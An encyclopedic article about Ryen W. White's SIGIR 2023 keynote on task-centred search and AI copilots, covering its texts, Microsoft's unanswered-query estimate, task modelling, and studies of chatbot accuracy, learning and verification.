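# Ryen W. White's SIGIR 2023 keynote "Tasks, Copilots, and the Future of Search"

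## The keynote, its setting and the texts that record it

"Tasks, Copilots, and the Future of Search" is a keynote that Ryen W. White, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, gave in July 2023 at SIGIR, the main conference on information retrieval. Information retrieval (IR) is the study of how people and systems find information, including through web search. White discussed what chat systems such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing Chat meant for search engines. He argued that search systems should support people's whole tasks, such as planning a trip, and that chat systems could take on part of that work. He also listed many research problems that the change raised.

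The 46th SIGIR conference ran in Taipei and online from 23 to 27 July. SIGIR's *Program Book Download* (2023), a timetable the organisers still marked as provisional, lists White's keynote at 16:00 on Wednesday 26 July, in the last slot before the closing session. Marc Najork of Google DeepMind had opened the main programme on Monday morning with a keynote on a closely related subject, search systems that write their own answers. Most of the paper sessions in between covered older topics, such as recommender systems and knowledge graphs, partly because SIGIR (2023) had set the deadline for full papers at 31 January, a week before Microsoft launched Bing Chat.

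### The speaker and his employer

At the time, White was General Manager and Deputy Lab Director of Microsoft Research in Redmond, and Vice Chair of SIGIR, the special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) that the conference is named after. He had led applied science for Microsoft's digital assistant, Cortana, and research by him and his team had gone into Bing, the company's search engine. According to his biography in SIGIR's *Keynotes*, he had published more than 300 articles on search and related areas, including large-scale studies of how people behave in search engines. He was the most central author in SIGIR's network of co-authors over its first 40 years.

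Copilots were the new element in the talk, but the part about tasks drew on work White had begun long before ChatGPT. *Navigating Complex Search Tasks with AI Copilots* (White, 2023), the article he later based on the keynote, cites papers he co-wrote on predicting when people will resume an interrupted search task (2012) and on supporting complex search tasks (2014).

White's employer, Microsoft, also had a stake in copilots. It had announced the new Bing on 7 February 2023, less than six months before the talk, and had promoted it as a copilot for the web. White opened his case with "recent estimates" that half of all web searches go unanswered. The abstract gives no source for this figure, but a footnote in the article cites Microsoft's own launch announcement for the new Bing. The figure may well be right, but it comes from a company explaining why people needed its product.

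However, White wrote in the abstract that moving every kind of search to copilots was neither practical nor necessary, and he listed things that searchers stood to lose. This position also suited Microsoft, because the company owned both a conventional search engine and a chat system.

### The basic concepts

A query is the words a person types into a search engine in one request. The engine returns a results page of links and short answers, and the person then opens pages, compares them and often types another query. White focused mainly on what he called complex search tasks, which are ill-defined or have several steps and take several queries, sometimes over several days or devices.

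A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then put to many uses. White's most frequent example was OpenAI's GPT-4. "Copilot" is Microsoft's word for an assistant that is built on such a model and works alongside a person. In the first version of the article, White listed four features of copilots: people talk to them in ordinary language, a foundation model powers them, developers can extend them with plugins and other tools, and each is confined to a domain or an application. Search is one such domain. Another is programming, where GitHub Copilot suggests code.

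Search copilots such as Bing Chat rely on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system first retrieves documents and gives them to the model, which bases its answer on them and can cite them.

### The dispute over direct answers

IR researchers had been arguing for two years about whether a search system should write answers at all. In *Generative Information Retrieval*, the abstract of his keynote, Najork attributed search engines' older practice of returning lists and excerpts to the technology available. A search engine is built around an index, which maps words, or numerical representations of meaning, to documents. The engine can use the index to find and rank documents that match a query, but not to combine what several documents contain into one answer.

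Large language models, the foundation models that produce text, offered a way around this. In training they learn facts and relations as well as vocabulary and grammar. They also continue whatever text a user supplies, so a suitable prompt can draw an answer out of them. In a 2021 paper subtitled "making domain experts out of dilettantes", Donald Metzler, Yi Tay, Dara Bahri and Najork saw this ability as a chance to rethink search. In Najork's summary, they argued that a system could meet an information need directly, instead of pointing people to sources as search engines had. Chirag Shah and Emily M. Bender replied in *Situating Search* (2022) that such a system was neither feasible nor desirable.

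As evidence of feasibility, Najork could point to the systems that established search engines and several new companies had released within the previous year, which were of the kind that Shah and Bender had rejected. These releases showed that companies could build such systems, but Najork still treated the quality of their answers as an open question. His list of open problems began with grounding, which means making sure that an answer rests on evidence, and with attributing each passage to a primary source. It also included handling questions that have no single factual answer, dealing with bias, and getting beyond the repetition of memorised facts. A sceptic about feasibility could have listed much the same problems. Najork had also co-written the 2021 proposal, so he was summarising a dispute in which he had taken a side.

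The arrival of products is much weaker evidence of desirability. Najork considered desirability mainly for the web as a whole, asking whether search engines should treat machine-written pages as equal to human-written ones, whether they could tell the two apart, and how the change would affect the business of people who publish on the web.

White's abstract in SIGIR's keynote listing considers copilots from the searcher's perspective. He acknowledged that people who let a machine write the answer give up some control, because they no longer refine their own queries or look through the results. He added that getting a single answer may give them fewer chances to learn or make unexpected discoveries. He still wanted copilots, as a complement to conventional search.

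This puts White somewhere between the two papers, although he did not argue with either in print, and no version of the article cites them. The people involved were not in separate camps, either. White took his picture of a task as a tree of goals and steps from a 2023 paper that he co-wrote with Shah, its lead author. The contents of SIGIR Forum's *December 2023, Volume 57 Number 2* (2023) list a joint report by Shah and White on a workshop about task-focused IR in the era of generative AI, and another report, co-written by Metzler, on a workshop about generative IR held the day after White's keynote.

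### What survives of the talk

There appears to be no public recording or transcript of the keynote. SIGIR made its videos available only to registered participants, and only until the end of 2023. Google lists slides for Najork's keynote, *Generative Information Retrieval (slides)* (2023), but no slides of White's talk seem to be public. Anyone who wants to know what White said in Taipei has to work from texts he wrote before and after the event.

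The abstract is the only one of these texts that predates the talk. SIGIR created its keynote page, where the abstract appears, on 5 May 2023 and last changed it on 20 July, six days before the talk. White begins with unanswered queries and complex tasks, then turns to copilots, which he expected to extend search from finding things to making them, for instance by helping to compose an email or prepare for an interview. He then covers the drawbacks for searchers and argues for keeping conventional search because models are expensive to run, many people are not used to searching by conversation, and existing engines already do many jobs very well. He ends with the research problems. The abstract is reliable evidence of what White planned to argue in July 2023, but not of how he put any particular point on the day or what he added.

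White then wrote an eight-page extended abstract, *Tasks, Copilots, and the Future of Search* (White, 2023), for the December 2023 issue of SIGIR Forum, the group's periodical. It is the only text from after the event that keeps the talk's title.

The fullest text is the article. White released the first version in November 2023 and a revision with a new title in April 2024. *Communications of the ACM*, the association's magazine, published it that September after more changes. White describes the article as based on the keynote, but even the first version contains material that he cannot have presented in July, including references to President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 and to several research papers from August to October. The article also develops at length many points that get only a phrase or a line in the abstract. The abstract is therefore better evidence of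 the views White held when he gave the talk, although it gives little detail.

### From copilots to agents

White (2024), in *Advancing the Search Frontier with AI Agents*, kept the structure of the first version and most of its sentences. The main differences are these:

| | First version, November 2023 | Revision, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Word for the assistant | Copilot | Agent, with "copilot" as Microsoft's name for it |
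| Word for the range of tasks that search can support | Task frontier | Search frontier |
| Diagram of the software layers | Microsoft's copilot stack, running on Microsoft's cloud | A general agent stack, running on the clouds of Microsoft, Google or Amazon |
| Systems given as examples | GitHub Copilot, Bing Chat, Google Bard | GitHub Copilot, Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini, Siri, Alexa, Auto-GPT |
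| Several assistants working together | One passage, under the heading of human control | A section of its own among the research problems |
| Assistants acting on their own initiative | Updates and suggestions, with permission | Also direct action, when the agent's uncertainty is low |

Some of these changes only updated the text or made it less of a Microsoft document. In the first version, White wrote that Microsoft's commitment to responsible AI "ensures that copilots are safe, secure, and transparent". In the revision, he wrote that agents need such a commitment from whoever builds them. The April text still has "copilot" in a few places where White evidently meant agents in general, but most of these were gone by the time the magazine printed the article.

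The new vocabulary also widened the subject. A copilot, by White's definition, keeps a person at the centre of the work, but his examples of agents include Auto-GPT, a program he called fully autonomous, which splits a goal into smaller tasks and carries them out. The renamed frontier also became broader. In both versions it marks the limit of what search systems can help people do, and White expected creative work to come within it. In the revision he added the ability to act on tasks "in the digital and physical worlds".

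In November White mentioned AutoGen, a framework in which several assistants work with each other and with people, to show that automation need not exclude people. By April he had developed this example into a section on cooperating agents as a research direction. He suggested that a group of agents could gather material from different sources, criticise and correct each other's answers, offer the searcher alternative solutions, and complete some parts of a task themselves, with people involved throughout. He cited studies in which several models working together reasoned better and made fewer factual errors than one alone. None of this appears in the July 2023 abstract.

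The revision is less clear about permission. Both versions include the rule that an assistant must take control only if the people concerned allow it. The April text adds that agents act directly when they are sufficiently certain, but that sentence mentions permission only for taking the initiative and providing updates. White may have intended permission to cover direct action too, but the wording is ambiguous, and the magazine version did not resolve it.

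In the *Communications of the ACM* version of *Advancing the Search Frontier with AI Agents*, White also describes a move from a world with only search engines to one that includes "answer engines", which combine several sources into a reply, and "action engines", which carry out tasks or find agents that can. Neither term appears in the two earlier versions. The idea behind "action engines" is older than the term. In November 2023, White described plugins as a way for models to act in the digital world and proposed starting with something as simple as making reservations.

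## Why search should be built around tasks

In White's account, a search begins before the query, when a person with a task, such as planning a holiday, finds that they don't know something they need to know. They search for it, and what they read changes what they look for next. White gives this reasoning in the article. His abstract in SIGIR's keynote listing states only the conclusion, that tasks drive people's interactions with search systems and that a system with a model of the task can support people better.

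The idea of the gap is much older than chat systems. White cites work on it by Nicholas Belkin from 1980 and Brenda Dervin from 1998. Belkin also co-wrote *Taking Search to Task* (Shah, White and colleagues, 2023), from which White took much of this part of his argument. The paper points out that people often "don't know what they don't know". A query can therefore be a poor guide even to the gap, let alone to the task behind it.

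A conventional search engine receives queries and clicks, and has to infer everything else. It can answer each query well and still leave the person with most of the work, such as deciding what to look up, in what order, and how to put the results together. White argues that search should be designed around tasks because people care about finishing their task, and an engine that handles one query at a time can't help much with it.

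### The task tree

White's article represents a task as a tree with three levels. The top level is the macrotask, the person's overall goal. The middle level contains subtasks, and the bottom level contains actions such as queries and clicks. His example is a holiday in Paris. The subtasks and queries in the rest of this example are invented for illustration.

Suppose the macrotask is planning a week in Paris in May. The subtasks might be getting there, finding somewhere to stay and deciding what to see. For travel, the person types "london paris train" and "cheap flights paris may". They type "hotels near gare du nord" for somewhere to stay and "louvre opening hours" for what to see. A conventional search engine receives only these queries.

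White describes three moves a system could make on the tree. Recognition goes up the tree, from actions to the goal. An engine that has received the train and hotel queries could infer that someone is planning a trip to Paris. It would have more trouble telling a holiday from a business trip, or a traveller from someone making arrangements for a relative. Shah and colleagues consider recognition the hardest move, because many tasks share the same steps and the engine has few actions to infer from.

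Decomposition moves down the task tree, breaking a goal into subtasks and then into actions. For a week in Paris, the system lists transport, accommodation and sights, then suggests queries or other actions for each. This is most useful to people who don't know what the task involves. For example, a first-time visitor might not think to book museum tickets in advance.

Prediction means suggesting the next step in a task. After "louvre opening hours", the engine might suggest "louvre tickets". It can also predict the next subtask, by suggesting hotels once the person has found a train. Airline websites already do something like this when they offer a hotel to a person who has just booked a flight. The system can base its predictions on what other people did next, without identifying the person's goal, but it will then sometimes offer a hotel to someone who is staying with friends.

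### How many searches fail

White says that many unanswered web searches belong to complex search tasks. He cites a launch post in which Microsoft (2023) estimated that half of the 10 billion queries made each day go unanswered, but the post gave no data or method for the estimate.

Yusuf Mehdi, the Microsoft executive who demonstrated the new Bing that day, explained more of the reasoning on stage by sorting queries into three types, according to captions for a video of the event on VoiceTube, a language-learning site. He said search engines did very well with navigational queries, which are searches for a particular website. They could handle simple informational queries, such as the weather, but not harder ones, such as whether a certain loveseat would fit in a certain car. They fell far short on "the final third", which included trip planning and complex shopping. He then used "simple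 math" to estimate that search engines handled roughly half of all queries poorly.

Mehdi didn't show the calculation. If the three types are equally common, half fail overall when all of the last type and half of the second fail: 1/3 + (1/2 × 1/3) = 1/2.

On this account, the estimate is a judgement about which types of query suit a search engine. Mehdi didn't mention any check on whether users had found what they wanted. The calculation counts trip planning and similar tasks as failures from the start, so White can't use the figure as evidence that searches fail because the tasks are complex.

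Mehdi also reported that people click back immediately after 40 percent of clicks on search links. This figure at least describes behaviour, but it doesn't measure why people go back. They may have seen the one fact they needed, or they may be comparing pages.

Microsoft's wording varied over the following months. On launch day, Mehdi made a much weaker claim in Axios' *How Bing's AI reboot could shake up the search business* (2023), that half of queries go unanswered "or at least without very good answers". In May, Microsoft (2023) wrote that "nearly half" of searches went unanswered, without calling it an estimate. In June, according to the transcript of Microsoft's *Bank of America Global Technology Conference* (2023), Mehdi said it was "at least half", "by our account".

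On the day the new Bing launched, Microsoft executives said in the *New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call* (2023) that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue to the company.

At most, Microsoft's estimate shows that the company, which could see Bing's logs, believed a large share of queries were of kinds that links serve badly. It doesn't establish a failure rate of 50 percent. But it gives White roughly the support he needs, because his argument works if complex tasks are common and search engines give little help with them.

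### Finding tasks in search logs

In *Supporting Complex Search Tasks* (2014), Hassan Awadallah, White and colleagues tried to learn from Bing's logs which steps belong together, so that the engine could suggest them to the next person with a similar goal.

They started with English searches from the United States in July 2013. They removed common queries for particular websites, along with sessions in which people seemed to be struggling to find one piece of information. They extracted 10.27 million queries from the rest and merged those with the same intent, such as "hotels in new york city" and "nyc hotel". They treated each of the resulting 7.69 million groups as a task.

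The next step was to link tasks that people tended to pursue together. Two tasks co-occurred if the same person searched for both within 48 hours. Popular tasks will often co-occur by accident, so the researchers used a measure that corrects for this, normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ] / ( −log p(x, y) )

Here p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities of the two tasks, and p(x, y) is the probability that they occur together. The result is 0 if the tasks are independent and approaches 1 if they nearly always occur together. The researchers dropped links weaker than 0.2, and after further pruning they had a network of over a million tasks and 35 million links. Their program started at the task that matched the current query and followed links at random, with strong links more likely to be chosen. It then recommended the tasks it had visited most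 often. For "cheap flights to grand cayman", the linked tasks included car rental, vacation rentals, the hurricane season and scuba diving. In terms of the later task tree, this method is prediction, and it uses other people's behaviour in place of knowledge of the searcher's goal.

To test the method, the researchers had 69 paid online judges rate suggestions for 300 queries. In one experiment, the judges compared the method's recommendations with a commercial search engine's related searches. A score of +1 means that they always preferred the recommendations, and −1 that they always preferred the related searches.

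| Quality judged | Score |
|---|---|
| Related to the original query | −0.60 |
| Interesting | +0.44 |
| Different from one another | +0.54 |
| Covers the steps of the task | +0.65 |

The negative score is partly by design, since the method was meant to lead people beyond their current query. It also points to a drawback, because someone who only wants a cheap flight may not welcome a suggestion about hurricanes. Hassan Awadallah and colleagues proposed holding such suggestions back until the person seemed to have finished with the current query. Even for the best version of the method, judges considered the list complete in only 49 percent of cases.

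The study is good evidence that logs contain information about how tasks relate to one another. But the judges rated lists and did not carry out the tasks, so the study doesn't show that people finish more tasks when a search engine uses that information. The researchers acknowledged this and called for laboratory studies next.

In *Taking Search to Task*, a perspective paper with no new experiment, Shah and colleagues complained that IR had mostly treated a search task as a collection of queries and had often ignored whether this helped people accomplish anything. The 2014 study fits that description fairly well, so White was criticising an approach he had used himself.

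### Why tasks are hard to model

Much of a task happens where a search engine can't observe it. A person planning a trip may read a guidebook, ask a friend or book through an app. Even within search logs, it is hard to tell where one task ends and another begins. Researchers commonly use the session, a run of activity without a long break, as a substitute, but people pursue several tasks in one session and return to a single task over several days. The 2014 study used fixed limits, ending a session after 30 idle minutes and linking tasks within 48 hours. These limits are practical but will split some tasks and merge others.

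A system also needs a way to store the task. Shah and colleagues distinguish explicit representations, such as trees and lists, from implicit ones, such as vectors (strings of numbers that a model learns from data). People can read and correct a tree, but an implicit representation handles large, untidy data better. The group had tried to get both advantages by hand-labelling search sessions with the stage of the task and the help the person could use, then training a model on the labels. On several real datasets, their labelling scheme was less comprehensive and less robust than they had hoped. They next proposed the tree as a framework for thinking about tasks. They expected the tree for a real task to change as the person worked and to become entangled with the trees of other tasks.

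In the article, White does not choose one way to represent tasks. In the April 2024 revision, he lists task modelling first among the research opportunities and suggests that systems could infer tasks from location, time and use of other applications as well as from searches.

Those signals would help with recognition, but they would also require a company to collect much more about people's lives. *Taking Search to Task* warns that the data might even come from people who don't use the system. White's article proposes technical protections that have yet to be developed for personal agents. They include federated learning, which trains a model on people's own devices so that their raw data stays there, and machine unlearning, which removes particular information from a trained model.

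Building search around tasks also risks steering people. Shah and colleagues give the example of a tool that makes booking a flight so easy that people stop looking for cheaper tickets. A search company could use its predictions to promote its own services. If the system guesses the task wrongly, the person has to do extra work to correct it.

### What people bring to chat

A chat system can avoid part of the inference problem because people can state the task themselves. Shah and colleagues contrast the query "lhr lax flights" with the sentence "I need to get to the LA office for Wednesday's big meeting". Both could lead to the same flight, but the sentence also reveals the purpose of the trip and the deadline, which a log of short queries would not contain. In their view, people write short queries because search engines have given them little reason to write anything else.

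In the first version of the article, White applies this to copilots. When people describe their goals in ordinary language, the system gets parts of the macrotask and subtasks directly instead of having to infer them from the bottom row of the tree. In the Paris example, a person might write that they want a quiet week in May with two small children and no museums before noon, which no sequence of hotel queries would reliably convey. The system still lacks anything the person leaves out, and a full description of someone's plans is more sensitive than a few keywords.

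The benefit therefore depends on whether people bring whole tasks to chat. In June 2023 Mehdi told investors that they did, contrasting a search for a cheap fare with a chat request for help planning a two-week trip to Kenya. He gave no figures, and he was promoting the product.

*Evolving Paradigms in Task-Based Search and Learning* (2025), a user study that compared Bing with Bing Copilot, offers a little direct evidence. Two participants began by pasting the entire description of their assigned task into the chat. Participants also needed to plan their searches less with Copilot. Because the researchers chose and wrote the tasks, the study shows that some people will give Copilot a whole task when they have a description ready, but not which tasks they would choose to bring or how fully they would describe them.

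*Working with AI* (2025) classified what people wanted from Bing Copilot by work activity and compared the results with the activities of the US workforce. Getting information, using knowledge and interpreting information for others were more common in Copilot use than in the workforce. This fits White's expectation that people would use copilots for knowledge work, but it is weak evidence that they bring harder tasks to chat than to search. "Getting information" could mean a week of research or looking up a single fact, and showing a difference from search would require comparing Copilot use with search engine queries instead of jobs.

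People may also find chat less useful as tasks become harder. In *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026), users of Microsoft 365 Copilot rated it most helpful for clearly structured work with text and saw limited benefit for complex or research-related feedback. Copilot is an office assistant, so the ratings may not carry over to search, but they suggest that a person could describe a complex task in full and still get little help.

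## How the work is divided between searcher and copilot

A copilot given a whole task takes over most of the work that a search engine leaves to the person. White writes in both versions of the article that copilot users don't need to split their goal into queries, scan results pages or combine what they read. They describe what they want and receive a finished answer, although they still have to decide whether to believe it.

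### The two processes, step by step

Suppose someone asks a copilot to plan a quiet week in Paris with two small children. The orchestrator, the software that passes material between the user, the foundation model and the search engine, sends the request and the earlier conversation to the model. The model writes search queries, perhaps "quiet family hotels paris" and "paris playgrounds". The search engine runs them, and the model may write more after it receives the first results. The model then writes an answer from the retrieved text, with links to the sources. For the weather or a share price, the orchestrator can also insert the search engine's ready-made answer.

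This is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and White gives three reasons for using it. It avoids retraining a very large model whenever facts change, gives the model recent and relevant information, and links the answer to pages that people can open.

Both processes can fail at any step:

| Step | With a search engine | With a copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the goal | The person keeps it in mind, so the engine has to guess it | The person types it in, but may leave out something important |
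| Writing queries | The person may not know the right words | The model may miss part of the goal |
| Finding pages | The engine may rank poor or outdated pages at the top | The same |
| Reading | The person may stop after one or two pages | The model may overlook or garble something in the retrieved text |
| Combining | The person may run out of time or patience | The model may add unsupported claims or cite the wrong page |
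| Checking | The person can compare pages while reading them | The person has to check a finished answer, and may not bother |

A person who reads several pages found with a search engine does some checking along the way, but checking a copilot's answer is a separate task that starts when the person already has an answer that looks complete.

A copilot depends heavily on the pages it retrieves. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues gave six language models web-search tools and asked them questions about the news. The models were weakest at finding the relevant reports, according to *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, a summary of the research on DeepLearning.AI's site. One possible reason, which White had raised in his article, is that engineers tune search rankings for human readers. He wanted researchers to find out whether a model needs a different ranking.

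RAG reduces but doesn't eliminate hallucination, in which a model makes false or nonsensical statements. White names gaps in the training data as one of the main causes, and retrieval can fill them. But the model still writes the answer itself, and nothing guarantees that each sentence matches the page it cites.

### Which tasks are hard for whom

White sorts tasks by how complex they are for the searcher and for the copilot. He draws them from Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning objectives that runs from remembering facts to creating something new. The table is the same in both versions of the article, apart from the change from "copilot" to "agent":

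| | Low complexity for the searcher | High complexity for the searcher |
|---|---|---|
| **Low complexity for the copilot** | Find, recognise, list, define | Create, evaluate, compare, predict |
| **High complexity for the copilot** | Verify, decide, teach, plan | Analyse, investigate, solve, invent |

White calls these examples anecdotal and gives no measurements for them. Some also fit badly with the rest of the article. He defines complexity for the copilot as the amount of computation and the number of requests a task takes, but he explains "verify" in terms of ability, saying that it is harder for machines to establish whether information is correct. He also lists "plan" as easy for the searcher, although his main example of a complex search task is planning a holiday.

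The table implies that the machine writes the draft, because creating is easy for it and hard for people, and that the person checks it, because verifying is easier for people. The person also specifies the task, because only they know what they want. White doesn't state this division as a rule, but it fits his view that searchers should be able to verify answers "with minimal effort". He asks designers to make verification easy, which suggests that it isn't always easy now.

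By late 2026, several of the table's entries were out of date as a guide to what machines can do, most clearly in mathematics. AI systems had solved problems that had been open for decades, so "solve" and "invent" are no longer reliably hard for machines. The entry for "verify" is also less accurate in mathematics, because a model can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean and a program can then check every step. These tasks may still take a great deal of computation, so they could stay in the same cells under White's definition.

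Most facts that people look up on the web have no such checker. Opening hours and voting rules don't follow from axioms, so someone has to consult a reliable, current source. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from the disinformation research group ISD, points out that US election procedures differ between states, and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. A copilot can compare several pages about a polling place, but they may all be out of date.

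### What happens to control

White says that copilots give searchers more control over the goal but less over the mechanics of search, and that searchers leave the writing of the answer entirely to the copilot.

In response to the objection that automation takes control away from searchers, White says the relationship is "not a zero sum game". He cites the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who argues that designers can increase both automation and control. Bing Chat, for instance, displayed the queries the model wrote, so a parent who saw it searching for nightclubs could correct it at once. White also suggests letting people ask for more specific or more varied answers, and linking each answer to exact pages instead of whole websites.

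The reply is convincing about control over the goal. *Evolving Paradigms in Task-Based Search and Learning*, which compares Bing with Bing Copilot, reports that some participants interrupted Copilot when an answer was too general and asked again. Sometimes they gave up and went back to ordinary search.

The argument is less convincing for the selection of sources. White writes that searchers want to know what information the system has left out, and why. Queries and citations show what the system looked for and what it used, but not the useful pages it never retrieved. A more detailed request doesn't solve this. The April 2024 revision still calls for user studies on how having less control over answers and more over the task affects people.

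### What happens to learning

Finding and reading pages takes time, but White notes that it also helps people learn. He expects copilots to offer "fewer, new, or simply different" opportunities to learn, and proposes that they recognise when someone wants to learn and provide explanations, instructional videos and sources to read.

*Evolving Paradigms in Task-Based Search and Learning*, a pilot study comparing Copilot with Bing, had mixed results. Its five students gave Copilot higher ratings for how much they felt they had learned, but two of them said in interviews that they had learned more with Bing, one because of the extra time spent reading. Participants grouped and labelled the material they collected with Bing, whereas with Copilot they mostly highlighted what they wanted and dropped the rest. Five people are too few to settle which tool helps people learn more.

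Melumad and Yun ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants (*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, 2025). In one that Hedrih describes (*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, 2026), 1,104 people used either Google or ChatGPT to research how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for a friend. Across the experiments Hedrih describes, people who used AI summaries spent less time learning, reported learning fewer new things, and wrote shorter and less original advice. In another experiment, 1,501 readers who didn't know where the advice came from found the AI-based advice less helpful and less trustworthy (infoDOCKET, *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search*, 2025).

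ChatGPT might have given people less varied information. To test this, the researchers gave 1,979 people the same facts, either as a set of linked websites or as a summary. They also compared ordinary Google results with Google's AI Overview, the machine-written answer at the top of the page, so that both groups used the same search engine. Melumad reports in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search* that the summaries led to shallower knowledge in both comparisons.

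These results support White's concern about reading and combining sources. But Hedrih notes that the participants were paid volunteers with little reason to care about the advice. The quality of their written advice is also only an indirect measure of what they know.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, used tests and found the opposite effect. They gave randomly chosen undergraduates access to AI while learning a new topic. Access raised test scores by 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 60th percentile, and the gain was still there a week later. *The calculator analogy*, a review of the benefits and risks of language models in education, also cites four large meta-analyses from 2025 that found mostly positive effects on achievement.

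The two experiments may be compatible, because the AI replaced different work in each. Melumad and Yun gave people a summary in place of the sources they would otherwise have read. Contractor and Reyes attribute part of their students' gains to spending less time writing and more time looking for information. This would mean that AI helps people learn when it frees time for engaging with the material, and harms learning when it replaces that engagement. No experiment has yet tested this explanation directly.

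White's abstract also mentioned a loss of unexpected discoveries. The evidence is thin and doesn't clearly support him. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary web browsing and linked the use of language models to more exploration by individuals and a shift in which parts of the web get attention. This is a correlation, and curious people may be more likely to use the models.

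### How much there is to check

If the machine drafts and the person checks, the person needs to check more when the drafts are wrong more often. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), an NPR report from the day before the US midterm elections, describes a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14 percent of the chatbots' answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in four for Microsoft's Copilot, the successor to Bing Chat, one in three for Anthropic's Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers. Anthropic said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it had found comparable results on the web version.

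An audit by the company Forum AI produced much higher figures. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, and nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The audit's headline figure, that 90 percent of election answers failed, also counts bias and poor choice of sources, so it isn't an error rate. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) adds that many of the flawed answers sounded confident, which removes one cue that might prompt a person to check.

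Chatbots do better on some kinds of question. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots did "surprisingly well" in a test of 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. This may be because fact-checkers have already written about many such stories, while a county's voting rules may appear on only one official page.

A copilot could therefore best help someone who wants to check voting rules by linking to that page. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* analysed 402 responses from early 2026 in Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania, and found that ChatGPT and Google's AI gave voters a link to their state's official election website less than half the time.

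Citations can also be wrong. In a 2025 test, Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight AI search products material from 200 news articles and asked them to identify each article and credit its source. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters*, the products answered wrongly more than 60 percent of the time. The best, Perplexity, was wrong 37 percent of the time. The Next Web claims that these numbers have not improved since, but it relies on the Forum AI audit, which measured something else. Companies have replaced many of the models tested in 2025, so the test's figures are weak evidence of how often current systems cite the wrong page.

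### Whether people check

*Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) tested what people do when an AI answer is wrong. The researchers asked each of 261 people one of three yes-or-no medical questions, such as whether traction helps low back pain, and let them search before answering. They randomly assigned each person to one of three search designs. The first showed ordinary search results. The second added an AI overview, which gave a false answer whenever someone asked the medical question directly. The third had the same overview and a chatbot that coached people in judging sources but refused to answer the question.

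| | Search results only | With AI overview | With AI overview and coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Opened at least one result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 5.33 | 5.27 | 5.08 |

The false overview did considerable damage. More than a third of the people who had it without the coach never opened a search result, though there was better evidence just below it. The group as a whole was about as confident as the people who had only search results, so its members had little sense that anything was wrong. Because the researchers planted the error, the experiment measures how people respond to a wrong answer, not how often they get one.

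The coach was supposed to make people check, but fewer than half of its group opened a result. Most started with the chat, and conversations averaged about three minutes in a study that the researchers expected to take seven. The group scored nearly 14 percentage points lower than the group with ordinary results. Bink and colleagues say that the coach's group performed as well because the gap fell short of the study's strict threshold for significance, but the data don't show that the two designs were equally good.

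Across all three groups, people who opened a result answered correctly 62 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for those who didn't. Opening pages may have helped, but more careful people may also have been more likely to open them.

Even the people who had only search results were wrong about a third of the time, so verifying answers may not be easy for searchers. The results were partly responsible. The correct answer to two of the three questions was "no", but short excerpts that answered only "yes" were about twice as common as those that answered only "no", and people overwhelmingly clicked on the "yes" ones.

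Adding links to an AI answer doesn't seem to be enough to make people check it either. When Melumad and Yun gave about 800 people a version of ChatGPT that linked to its sources, only about one in four clicked on any link, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*. These people still learned less than those who used Google. Melumad plans to study tools that slow people down so that they engage with the material. The coaching experiment suggests that many users would resist such tools. One told the chatbot, "if i knew that i wouldnt need you", and another wanted it to do all the research and report the result.

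White hoped to make checking quick enough that people would do it without leaving the chat. That would help them catch a citation that doesn't support its sentence, but not a sentence that accurately repeats an outdated page. Some people now leave the checking to AI as well. *Voters are using AI to fact check*, an anchorchange newsletter by one of the experts who worked on the Forum AI audit, reports from its own polling that voters use chatbots to check political claims.

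## Search beside chat, and the research problems the talk set

In the keynote abstract, White described the research problems that copilots raised as opportunities for IR researchers, some of whom were wondering in 2023 whether their field still mattered. In the first version of the article, he called chat "a complement not a replacement" for search engines.

In one sense this is true of any copilot that uses RAG, because it needs a search engine even if nobody looks at a results page. But White also expected people to keep using results pages, and he wanted search companies to offer search and chat together.

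### Choosing between search and chat

In the abstract and both versions of the article, White gave the same three reasons for keeping conventional search: the cost of running models, people's unfamiliarity with conversational search, and the many jobs that search engines already do well, such as finding a known website or a single fact.

In the keynote's abstract, White left the choice between search and chat to the searcher. By November he also suggested that a company could offer one box for all requests and automatically send each to search or chat. The system would estimate a task's complexity from earlier searches for similar tasks, for instance by counting how often people reformulated their queries.

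Suppose a search company sends a request to chat if people with similar tasks reformulated their query more than three times on average. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Request | Average reformulations in the past | Destination |
|---|---|---|
| Louvre opening hours | 0.2 | Results page |
| Hotels near Gare du Nord | 1.5 | Results page |
| A quiet week in Paris with two small children | 6 | Chat |

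Suppose also that a results page costs the company 1 unit and a chat answer costs 12 (3 for searches and 9 for the model). If 10 of every 100 requests are complex, sending all 100 to chat costs 1,200 units. Routing only the complex ones to chat costs 210, with 90 for the simple requests and 120 for the complex ones.

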